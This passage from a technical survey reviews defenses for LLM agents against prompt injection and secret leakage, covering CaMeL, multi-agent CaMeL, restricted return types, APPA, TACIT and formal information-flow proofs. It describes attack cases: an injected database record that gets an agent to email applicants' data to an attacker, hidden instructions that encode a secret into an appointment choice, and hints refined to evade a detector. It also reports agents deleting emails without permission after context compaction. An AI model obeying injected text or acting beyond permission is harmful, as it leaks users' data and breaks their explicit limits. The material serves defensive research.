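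CaMeL does not stop false information from influencing which of its existing branches a program takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included dismissing cookie banners. Similarly, an optician's message could contain the false claim that only Tuesdays are free. If the hospital's program has a branch for that case, it will take that branch.

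### When protected agents talk to each other

Giving every agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the team. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A record in the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

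The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated the record as data and never showed it to their planners. But the orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into a sentence beginning "Send this summary to Julie" and passed the sentence to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the orchestrator as its user's instructions, so its planner read the injected text and added a step that emailed the details to the attacker.

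Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this with a protocol called multi-CaMeL, in which a message between agents has two parts. One is an instruction that the receiving planner may read, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other is a set of variables that the planner can use but not see. Across the five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent had crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

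A variable keeps its permissions when one agent sends it to another, which matters for need-to-know. If the records agent sends the treatment dates to the calendar agent as a variable, the list of permitted readers goes with them. The experiments used no policies about readers, so this part of the protocol is untested.

### From resisting injections to keeping secrets

Willison designed the dual-model pattern to defend against prompt injection, not to keep secrets. If the patient's request mentions chemotherapy, the planner can repeat that to the optician without breaking the pattern's rules. The planner can also send the optician a variable that contains the whole medical file, even though it hasn't read the file.

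*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines an agent as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys outside text. Disclosures that the plan already allows therefore don't count as security failures. In one example, a user has authorized an agent to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an email says "send your calendar" and the agent does so, it still counts as secure, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same disclosure. An agent that sent a password reset code in response to an injection would not be secure, because the plan never releases the code.

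The quarantined model can also leak a secret through a valid answer. Suppose the hospital gives it both the optician's message and the treatment dates, and asks it to choose one of the offered times. The message contains a hidden instruction to choose ten o'clock if the patient is having chemotherapy and eleven if not. The model has no tools and returns only a time, yet the optician's side learns the secret when the hospital accepts the appointment. Dongol allows for this by assuming that the attacker decides how the answer depends on everything in the query, including any secrets.

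To protect a secret, the hospital has to change which model may read what, and what may come back.

| | Against prompt injection | To keep a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the planner | Text a stranger could have written | The protected fact |
| Who may read it | Any model without tools | Only a model inside the compartment |
| What may come back | Anything that cannot act as an instruction | Only what the policy releases, added up over all answers |

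The reading model in the last column must have no tools, and its provider and logs must be inside the compartment. Otherwise, the secret leaves the compartment when the model reads it. The model also should not read strangers' text in the same context as the secret. In the hospital, ordinary code could turn the optician's message into a list of dates and times before a model compares it with the treatment dates.

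Some systems already separate models this way. In *PlanTwin* (2026), a cloud model plans from an abstract description of the user's files. Trusted software on the user's side holds the real files, checks and carries out the plan, and cleans the results before the planner sees them. The purpose is to keep secrets from the planner, whereas Willison's design protects the planner from being deceived.

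*PrivacyGuard* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate a screen. It replaces personal details with references, which the user's device turns back into the real values when it acts. The remote planner gets no direct signal that a reference worked, but the next screenshot may show the effect of the action. Any feedback to the planner is a return channel, even if nobody designed it as one, so a planner could vary its actions and learn about the hidden values from the results. *PrivacyGuard*'s guarantees do not cover such deliberate probing.

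### What may come back to the planner

The safest return channel carries only variable names. Because the planner never sees the contents of the variables, an injection in them can't reach it, but the planner also can't make decisions that depend on those contents. Hu and colleagues showed how much this limits an agent that repairs software. They let a quarantined model read the bug reports but blocked it from passing any information to the planner. The agent fixed none of 232 bugs, whereas an undefended agent fixed 61.2%.

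#### Restricted data types

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) let the quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a set of options, reasoning that an attacker can't write their own instructions in any of these. The model can return several values together, but the designer limits the length of any list of values so that an attacker can't use it to spell out text.

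They built three agents this way. A shopping agent received two scores out of ten for each customer review, one for the review's relevance and one for how strongly it supported the product. A calendar agent received the meeting times the other person had suggested in an email. A bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and the files and line numbers to look at.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted types | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, restricted types |
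|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The first two agents lost nothing because they needed only a few scores or times. The third agent did worse because bug reports contain explanations that are hard to reduce to line numbers. Jacob and colleagues also needed a good deal of trial and error to find a format that worked for bugs.

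The calendar agent's problem is similar to the hospital's, but the test covered only part of it. The attack asked for the user's event descriptions, and the researchers searched the outgoing emails for a marker planted in those descriptions. The test would have missed an agent that revealed a recurring commitment by offering every day except alternate Tuesdays.

The data types also don't prevent secrets from leaking. A whole number can't carry instructions to a planner, but if it has no upper limit, it can encode an entire medical file. Jacob and colleagues let the planner send anything to the quarantined model, which they consider harmless because the quarantined model can't act. This is a serious gap for secrecy, since the planner could pass the treatment dates to a model that is reading the optician's message, and an injection in that message could make the model encode them in its answer.

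#### A fixed menu

A short list of answers, fixed before the reading model sees the secret, puts a definite limit on what can come back. Suppose the records agent may answer a proposed appointment only with "accept", "offer another day" or "ask the patient". One answer carries at most

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

That is too little to reveal a schedule, but the limit applies to each call. Twenty calls can produce

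3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

different sequences of answers, so they can tell apart about 3.5 billion cases. This holds even if each question depends on the answers so far.

Small secrets take far fewer calls to extract. If each question has three possible answers, three well-chosen questions could be enough to find the day of a fortnightly treatment, because 3³ = 27, and eleven could pick out one diagnosis from 70,000, because 3¹¹ = 177,147. An optician's agent that only proposes appointments would learn more slowly, since each refusal rules out little. A hijacked planner that can word its own questions could come close to this rate.

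Any other outcome the planner can see also counts as an answer. Dongol warns that an observer may learn from requests that the monitor refuses. If the planner can see a refusal, the menu effectively has four answers instead of three, and twenty calls can distinguish 4²⁰ cases, about 1.1 trillion. The hospital should therefore limit the total number of calls for each patient across all conversations, because otherwise the optician's agent could start again the next day.

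When a menu is too rigid, a designer might allow short pieces of text instead. A paper on secure agent designs proposes letting a quarantined model describe unfamiliar software to a programming agent using function names of up to 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that this is safe, because a name such as run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance could itself suggest a destructive command. The limit doesn't protect secrets either, since a 24-character name such as chemo_alternate_tuesdays could reveal a patient's treatment schedule.

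#### Short hints

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent on the assumption that some free text has to come back from the model that reads, so they try to keep that text short. An Explore Agent reads the outside text but can't act, so a Safe Agent that can't read the text takes the actions. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and sends it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters about what to do next. The hint can be short because the two agents already share most of the context. A separate detector model blocks hints that look like injections.

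This recovers almost all the lost performance. On the bug-fixing tasks, Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of bugs and none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, it completed 62.9% of tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. The only large drop was in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. On the bug-fixing tasks with 100-character hints, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as an undefended agent.

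The design's security depends on the assumption that, with current models, a short injection is unlikely to both evade the detector and persuade the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues tested this by having an attacking model refine malicious hints over 100 rounds, then planting an instruction that told the Explore Agent to copy them. The Explore Agent copied them every time, and the Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never succeeded again, so its successes were partly due to chance, but an attacker can try more than once. Longer hints improved performance but also made attacks more likely to succeed. The researchers acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee.

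Limiting message length does little to protect a small secret, as with a private agent's mail to a researcher. "Chemotherapy every second Tuesday" is 33 characters long, and a cooperative Explore Agent might well send it as the most useful hint available. The detector checks for instructions, so it isn't designed to catch this phrase.

| What comes back | Can it carry an injected instruction? | What it can reveal about a secret |
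|---|---|---|
| Variable names only | No | Nothing about the contents |
| Numbers, yes or no, listed choices | No | Anything, if a number has no limit |
| One of three fixed answers | No | At most 1.58 bits per call |
| A hint of up to 100 characters | Yes, a short one | A diagnosis and its schedule |

For the hospital, the fixed menu is the best compromise, provided that somebody counts the calls.

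### Disposable branches

The designs so far keep the reading and acting models apart permanently. *APPA* lets an ordinary agent create a separate reader only when it needs one, and combines this with labels for readers and trust, like those in FIDES. When the agent has to read something that would restrict its label, it can do the reading in a disposable child branch:

1. The parent fixes the format of the answer before the child reads anything. The format may include yes-or-no values, numbers within a set range, choices from a closed list, and lists of limited length. It may not include free text or unlimited numbers.
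2. The child starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and with the parent's label.
3. The child reads the data. Its own label becomes more restrictive, but the parent's stays as it was.
4. The child returns an answer, and a monitor checks that it fits the format. The system then discards the child's conversation.

The parent can also abandon the child and take nothing back from it. Neither option undoes anything the child did in the outside world, such as sending an email.

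The child has to inherit the parent's label because it also inherits the parent's conversation. If the child began with a clean label, an agent that had read the treatment dates could create a child that could send them to the optician. But inheriting the label does not limit what the child knows. If the parent had read the treatment dates, a child created to read the optician's website would have them in its context too. To enforce need-to-know, a hospital would have to create the child before the parent read the dates, or start a separate agent with a short brief.

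*APPA* also states that a valid format "declassifies nothing". A choice from a closed list can still carry a few bits of a secret, and an attacker who controls the child can make it return a false answer that fits the format. The monitor checks only the format, so the people running the system have to write a rule for whether the parent may treat the answer as trusted or show it to more people than the child could.

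Branches are one of several ways in which *APPA* tries to keep an agent working after a refusal. The monitor predicts the label that an action would produce before allowing it. This catches, for example, a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single step. If the action would break the policy, the monitor looks for a permitted way forward:

- The agent may first have to complete a required step, such as logging a legal check.
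- An authorized person or program may approve that one action, without changing any label.
- An approved tool may remove the confidential parts of the data.
- A child branch may do the reading.

The researchers tested this in 6,600 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of these runs, 3,600 used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks with attacks, and 3,000 used Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks they wrote themselves. In one Bench-Corp task, the agent has to find the name of a new employee's "onboarding buddy" in a confidential personnel file and email the name without any other personal details. The runs covered five versions of the agent, some with no protection.

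No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with *APPA* fully switched on. Depending on the model and the instructions, it completed 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp tasks, about as many as unprotected agents did. On AgentThreatBench it completed 64.2% to 76.7%, compared with 83% to 98% for unprotected agents.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp:

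| Version | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Full *APPA* | 88.0% | 0% |
| Without child branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| Without recovery plans after a refusal | 35.0% | 0% |

In these tests, the refusals alone provided the security, and the branches and recovery plans made the agent useful again. Part of the effect's size comes from the benchmark, whose tasks were designed to exercise these features. There were also only 20 tasks, each repeated several times, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

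The comparison with FIDES needs more caution. Two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded against them. But *APPA* used its own configurations of FIDES, with policies that left out many of the rules the tasks required, such as exactly who may receive each document. *APPA* states that the results apply only to these configurations. With one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, both versions of FIDES completed more of AgentThreatBench than *APPA* did under ordinary instructions.

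A smaller test is closer to need-to-know. In 30 runs the agent had to send a record to someone entitled to it, and in another 30 it had to withhold a record from someone not entitled to it. *APPA* sent the record in 24 of the first 30 runs and withheld it in all of the second 30. Both versions of FIDES withheld the record in all 60 runs because their policies did not link each record to its own recipients.

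In the hospital example, the records agent could create a child agent before opening the medical file and restrict the child's answer to one of the optician's eight free appointments. The child would read the treatment dates and choose a time, and the dates would be discarded with its conversation. The chosen time would still carry a label that bars the optician from seeing it, so someone at the hospital would have to write a rule that releases it and decide how many times the optician may ask.

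## Enforcing secrecy with types and proofs

A reference monitor checks an agent's messages one at a time while the agent works. When an agent writes its plan as a program, as CaMeL's planner does, other software can check the whole program before it runs and reject it if a secret could reach a public output. An information-flow type system is a set of rules for making this check.

Programming languages use types to catch mistakes such as adding a number to a name. An information-flow type system also gives each variable a security type. In the simplest version, H (high) marks secret data and L (low) marks public data. Denning proposed such checks in the 1970s but justified them only informally. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine rewrote them as typing rules and proved that a program that passes them never copies a secret into a public variable.

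### Typing rules for assignment and branching

In the rules, γ is the list of variables with their security types, and γ ⊢ *e* : τ means that, given this list, the expression *e* has type τ. A command has type τ *cmd* if it changes only variables of level τ or higher. The rule for storing the value of *e* in a variable *x* is

```
γ ⊢ x : τ var      γ ⊢ e : τ
-----------------------------
γ ⊢ x := e : τ cmd
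```

If both statements above the line hold, so does the one below it. The variable and the value must have the same level, and the whole command then gets that level too. For a condition *b* and two commands *p* and *q*, the rule for a branch is

```
γ ⊢ b : τ      γ ⊢ p : τ cmd      γ ⊢ q : τ cmd
------------------------------------------------
γ ⊢ if b then p else q : τ cmd
```

The condition and both branches must share a level, because anyone who sees which branch ran learns something about the condition.

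Two one-way conversions make the rules less rigid. An L value may count as H, since copying public data into a secret variable is harmless. A command of type H *cmd* may count as L *cmd*, since a command that changes only secret variables also meets the weaker condition for L *cmd*.

Suppose a program in the hospital compares the day the optician has offered (L) with the day of the patient's treatment (H). It stores the result in `clash` (H), which stays with the records agent:

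```
if offered_day = treatment_day then
    clash := 1
else
    clash := 0
```

The comparison involves a secret, so its type is H. Both assignments change an H variable, so both have type H *cmd*. Everything agrees, and the type checker accepts the program. Now suppose the program sets `reply` (L) instead, which the optician will see:

```
if offered_day = treatment_day then
    reply := 0
else
    reply := 1
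```

The condition is still H, but the assignments have type L *cmd*, which can't count as H *cmd*. No choice of τ satisfies the rule, so the checker rejects the program. Neither assignment mentions the treatment day, but `reply` would reveal whether the offered day is a treatment day.

The rules can reject a program that reveals nothing. For example, the checker rejects the program even if both branches set `reply` to 1, because it compares levels and not values. It would also reject a program that sends the optician a time chosen to avoid the treatment, so the hospital would need a deliberate release here too.

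Smith explains in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* that programmers can label by hand only the variables they care about and have software infer the rest. The inference is efficient when the labels form a lattice, as reader sets do.

The guarantee is a form of noninterference. Let μ and ν be two states of the program's memory that agree on every L variable, written μ ~L ν. If a program that passes the checker finishes from both states, leaving memories μ′ and ν′, then

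μ ~L ν  ⟹  μ′ ~L ν′

The public variables still agree between the two runs after a branch. If the condition is L, it has the same value in both runs, so both take the same branch. If the condition is H, the runs may take different branches, but those branches can change only H variables.

The theorem covers only the final values of public variables, not other behavior an observer might notice. Smith describes a program that loops forever unless a secret is zero. It passes the checker, but anyone waiting for it to finish learns something about the secret. On one server, another program took twice as long when the secret was zero, because of how the processor stored recent data.

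Smith also describes three programs that run at the same time and share memory. Each passes the checker on its own, but together they copy a secret into a public variable. Agents that work in parallel on a shared store could do the same, so checking each agent's program separately isn't enough.

A further problem is that a language model's replies are random, so the same input can produce different replies. Volpano and colleagues point out that their theorem fails once a program can put a random number in a public variable, because two runs from the same memory may then end differently.

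### Scala programs that cannot read what they handle

A compiler can apply typing rules to the code a language model writes, though not to the model itself. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built on this idea. The agent submits short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly, and each program runs only if the compiler accepts it.

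Here a capability is a program value that gives access to something outside the program, such as a file or network connection. (CaMeL uses the same word for its tags on data.) The type of each function lists the capabilities it uses. A function that uses none is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't save, send or print anything.

TACIT keeps secret values in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can work on the contents only by handing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions. For example:

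```
val dates = readClassified("treatment_dates.txt")
val size  = dates.map(text => text.length)
val leak  = dates.map(text => { outbox.write(text); text })
```

The compiler accepts the second line, and the result stays in a wrapper. It rejects the third line because the function uses `outbox`, a capability for writing to a file. The same restriction stops implicit flows. The agent can't base a decision on the treatment dates outside `map` because it can't unwrap them there, and it can't send a reply from inside `map`.

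If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents on a separate channel and the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. When a task requires judgement, the program can pass the wrapped text to a trusted model on the user's own computers, and that model's answer is also wrapped. A cloud-based orchestrator could have the local model choose an appointment that avoids the treatment dates, without the dates entering the orchestrator's context. The chosen time would also be wrapped, so before the agent could send it to the optician, the hospital would have to add a release function to the library that connects the agent's programs to the outside world.

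TACIT's guarantee depends on the compiler, the trusted model, and that library, about 1,000 lines of which are reusable. The compiler must also forbid features that could bypass the types, such as unchecked type conversions.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets, some by posing as an administrator. This gave 131 trials for each model, with and without the wrapper.

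| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapped | Trials without a leak, unwrapped | Tasks completed, wrapped | Tasks completed, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2. With it, neither model leaked anything, so the protection did not depend on how well the model resisted manipulation. The higher completion rates with the wrapper are weaker evidence, because Claude often ran out of time or turns in the unwrapped trials and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

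Writing Scala did not make the agents noticeably worse at ordinary work. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs than with normal tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with typed programs and 43.3% without them. These comparisons measure the effect of writing typed code, not the effect of working with data the agent can't see.

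On AgentDojo, one attack in 1,926 succeeded against TACIT, and only because the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion as comparable to CaMeL's. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, however, TACIT completed 52.9% of the workspace tasks against CaMeL's 81.4%, and 47.6% of the Slack tasks against 68.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 64.3% of the travel tasks against CaMeL's 1.4%.

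TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through timing. A pure function could take longer on treatment days, and the agent could measure the delay. If the agent is allowed to start an outside program, the compiler also can't check what that program does. An agent could give a subagent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler would reject any code that used any others. Odersky and colleagues have not yet tested teams of agents, however.

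*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies types to subagents in a system where agents write Haskell. A program can call a subagent, and the type of the surrounding code determines what that subagent may do. The subagent works under its parent's policy or a stricter one. For example, a parent can require a whole number as the answer and forbid any effect on the outside world.

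For information flow, Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an existing Haskell library that checks labels while the program runs, so a violation stops the program partway through instead of preventing it from starting. They tested the worst case on AgentDojo's Slack tasks by making each subagent that read an injection follow it. Across 735 attacks on each of four models, the policies reduced the success rate from 16–42%, depending on the model, to zero. The policies also blocked legitimate work, and task completion under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

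### A calculus for conversations

The LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, also tracks labels at run time. It has no static type system, partly because a model may write new code during a run. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed it so that they could prove a noninterference theorem about every program in the language, including those a model generates.

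Every value carries a label. So does the conversation with the model, whose label combines those of all the messages sent in it. The model's reply gets the conversation's label, since anything in the conversation may have influenced it. Two operations keep these labels from spreading:

- `fork` runs part of a program on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original and keeps only the result.
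- `clear` empties the current conversation.

Together they can express the quarantined model of the dual-model pattern. In the hospital, a program could fork the conversation, clear the copy, and ask the model which of the optician's times avoids the treatment dates. The answer would be labeled secret, but the dates would not appear in the main conversation, which would stay labeled public. A programmer can create this separation wherever a task requires it instead of building it permanently into the system.

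The interpreter, which runs the programs, also tracks the labels of the conditions that led to the current step. Suppose a program adds "Be apologetic" to a public conversation only if the offered day is a treatment day. The interpreter stops the program before it adds the message. Marking the conversation as secret at that point would still reveal that the offered day is a treatment day, because on other days the program would add nothing and the conversation would stay public.

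#### The theorem

Garby and colleagues' theorem compares two starting points that look the same to an observer who may see data only up to some label *m*. In symbols,

C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁  ⟹  ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

where

- C₀ and C₁ are the starting conversations, and e₀ and e₁ are the programs with their data;
- ~ₘ means that two things look the same to the observer;
- pc is the label of the decisions made so far;
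- ⟦…⟧ₘ gives the probability of each final result as the observer sees it;
- ⌣ means that two sets of probabilities are compatible.

If two starting states differ only in hidden data, the probabilities of what the observer sees at the end must be compatible. The probabilities of the results may add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the chance that the program never finishes. A run counts as unfinished if the interpreter stops it for breaking a policy.

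Two sets of probabilities, μ and ν, are compatible if a third set, ω, is at least as large as both for every result and still adds up to no more than one. Suppose two programs each send the optician a day:

| Program | Patient | "Thursday" | "Friday" | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has chemotherapy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A | Does not | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | Has chemotherapy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
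| B | Does not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For program A, ω would have to be at least 0.9 for each day, which adds up to at least 1.8. The two rows are therefore incompatible, and the theorem rules out the program. For program B, ω can be 0.5 for each day, which adds up to exactly one, so the theorem permits the program even though the only patients it doesn't reply to are those who have chemotherapy.

This is what "termination-insensitive" leaves out. A secret may affect whether a program finishes, and an observer who notices the silence can learn from it. Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference. Let Δ be half the sum of the differences between the two patients' probabilities for each reply, and let *d*₀ and *d*₁ be the chances that the program doesn't finish. Then

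Δ ≤ (*d*₀ + *d*₁) / 2

For program B, both sides equal 0.25. If a program always finishes, the right-hand side is zero, so the two patients' probabilities must be identical. The limit applies to a single run, so an observer who can have the program rerun may learn more each time.

Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter in Lean, and Lean checked the proofs. The theorem applies to the program that calls the model, so there is no separate, unverified version that could behave differently.

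### Two gaps in CaMeL

CaMeL also tracks labels through a program, but it has no comparable theorem. Garby and colleagues found two ways it can leak secrets.

CaMeL changes a variable's label only in the branch that runs. Adapted to the hospital, their example looks like this:

```
day_is_free = True
clash = True
if offered_day in treatment_dates:
    day_is_free = False
if day_is_free:
    clash = False
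if clash:
    send_email(optician, "Please offer another day.")
```

On a treatment day, the program sets `day_is_free` to False, and CaMeL labels that variable secret. The next branch doesn't run, so `clash` remains True and keeps its public label. CaMeL then allows the email because the condition for sending it, `clash`, is labeled public. On any other day, the program sets `clash` to False and sends nothing. The optician can therefore tell which days are treatment days.

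The typing rules of Volpano and colleagues would reject this program. `day_is_free` must be H because the program changes it under a secret condition, and `clash` must then be H for the same reason. An H condition can't control a public email. The rules catch the problem because they check both branches, while CaMeL tracks only the one that runs. A cooperating planner would have little reason to write this exact program, but ordinary code often sets a default value and changes it in one branch.

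The other gap is outside the interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop has the planner try again, and CaMeL doesn't track the information that passes through that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Four bits are enough to identify the day of a fortnightly treatment. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the planner, but without a formal guarantee.

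A termination-insensitive guarantee allows a program to leak one bit per run. The leak becomes serious because the untracked loop can repeat the run freely, so a designer has to track the code that restarts a program as carefully as the program itself. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, avoids the problem by having the planner test and correct its program in an artificial world, where failures reveal nothing about real data, before running it on the real accounts or files.

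### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues compared Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. Randori's planner may endorse untrusted data (mark it as trusted) when it writes the program. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not reported | 54.2% |
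| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% |

With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL without checks may be due to chance. Randori's lead over CaMeL with checks is larger, but Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which could explain part of that lead.

Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had endorsed the file, so the label checks let the payment through.

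The labels account for only part of the low number. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed tools that a program written for the user's task would never call. Those attacks would usually have failed even without labels, because the planner writes the program before it reads the attacker's text.

### What a proof covers

Users of a security proof need to know which software it covers and what it assumes. For each main theorem about L3M, Eisenach and colleagues list what it depends on and what it leaves open. One theorem states that a file tool can't name a path outside an agent's own folders. It covers only the text of the path, and an ordinary run-time check handles links that lead elsewhere. Another states that an agent starts with only the tokens its grant allows. The build process prevents agents from forging tokens, but no theorem covers that process.

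The theorem about the LLMbda calculus covers the program around the model, however the model behaves. It compares what observers see when a program ends, and the company that runs the model isn't one of those observers. If the hospital sends the treatment dates to a cloud model in a forked conversation, the company receives them even though the program later discards the fork. TACIT protects against this because Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud model as untrusted and let only the local model read wrapped text.

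All of these guarantees depend on correct labels, so a program can still send out a secret that the hospital has labelled public. It can also send out a secret if a programmer forgets to put a label check on the tool that sends email.

Authorized releases are harder because they are deliberate exceptions to the theorem. Volpano and colleagues found that their proof no longer held if a program could declare untrusted data trusted, and that it was difficult to say what guarantee remained. Garby and colleagues partly answer this by proving that endorsing untrusted data can't weaken the protection of secrets, even if an attacker chooses the data. Their method would also work for declassifying a secret, but then only the guarantee about trust would survive. The hospital needs to declassify an appointment time, so it has to decide for itself how much that time may reveal.

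A proof also does not cover what someone infers by combining several authorized releases. If the optician works out the fortnightly pattern from a year of appointment times, the program has still followed every rule, because the hospital allowed those messages and the optician made the inference outside the program.

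## What survives summarization and paraphrase

A type checker can follow the treatment dates through a program because the program moves them between named variables. But agents also reword information when they pass it on. The records agent summarizes a file, the orchestrator turns the summary into a brief, and a week later an agent condenses its notes to make room for new ones. By then "chemotherapy every second Tuesday" may have become "a standing commitment early in alternate weeks", which shares no words with the original.

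When an agent rewrites a sentence that contains a secret, software may lose track of where the new sentence came from, and people may assume that it no longer gives the secret away. These problems are separate, because whether a sentence is correctly labelled does not determine how much it reveals to whoever reads it.

A filter that searches for matching strings fails once the text is reworded. A label on the whole context survives rewording, but it also blocks harmless text. The label survives only if ordinary code copies it every time text moves, and designers easily overlook some of the ways agents move text.

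### Labels through compaction and memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for hours has to compact its context by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists compaction among eight points where the code around a model moves information. Others include writing to memory, merging old memories and delegating to a subagent. If the code drops a label at any of these points, later checks treat the text as unrestricted.

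Copying every label faithfully leads to label creep, because a summary has to combine the labels of all the messages in it. One mention of chemotherapy would make the whole summary unreadable to the optician. Shah and Kathrotia suggest several ways around this:

- An agent can summarize trusted and untrusted messages separately. The hospital would need a separate summary for each reader set.
- It can replace old tool results with placeholders and fetch the originals again when it needs them.
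- It can keep the restricted results in variables, as FIDES does.
- It can record the origin of each claim in the summary.

The last option would be the most precise, but it requires working out which source each claim came from. Siddiqui and colleagues found that models are unreliable at this.

For auditing, Shah and Kathrotia have the code write a record at every transfer, with the labels and a fingerprint of each text that went in and came out. The record links a summary to its sources however much the wording has changed. In 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults, the full records exposed 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, while a log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%. Without the links between texts, an auditor could find the step that caused a fault in only 48.3% of faulty runs. The records were designed to catch the kinds of faults that were planted, so the figures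 are weak evidence of how often such faults occur in live systems.

Some agent software loses the origin of a message before the summarizing model reads it. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that five of nine coding agents flattened the conversation into plain text. In those five, a forged user message passed into the summary as genuine at least 87% of the time. This never happened in the four agents that kept each message's type.

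Compaction can also delete the instruction to keep a secret. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to limits that a user sets on how an agent works, including limits on what it may disclose. On average, only 17% of them survived in the summary. With GPT-5.4-mini, retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction and deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced this to 13. When Wang and colleagues extracted the limits and kept them outside the summary, over 90% survived.

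Long-term memory has a similar weakness. Agents periodically merge old notes, and *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests whether a merged note keeps the qualifications of its source. For example, "a colleague suggested that the user might prefer mornings" might become "the user prefers mornings". Shah and Kathrotia report that this kind of loss occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested, and that storing a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorized actions that followed. A note marked "for the records agent only" could lose its restriction in the same way if the mark is part of the text.

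A stored result can also depend on a secret without containing it. Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, give the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to compile a list of valuable customers. The list contains only customer numbers, so an ordinary shared memory will give it to a marketing agent that has no right to see incomes. Their system stores each result *a* with the database columns used at each step of the calculation, C₁ to Cₖ. If S is the set of all sensitive columns, the result depends on

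S(*a*) = (C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ) ∩ S

and department *d* receives it only if S(*a*) ⊆ P(*d*), where P(*d*) is the set of columns the department may see. A memory without this check had leakage rates of 18.8% to 25.5%. The check removed the leaks and preserved about 82% of the reuse that makes a shared memory worthwhile.

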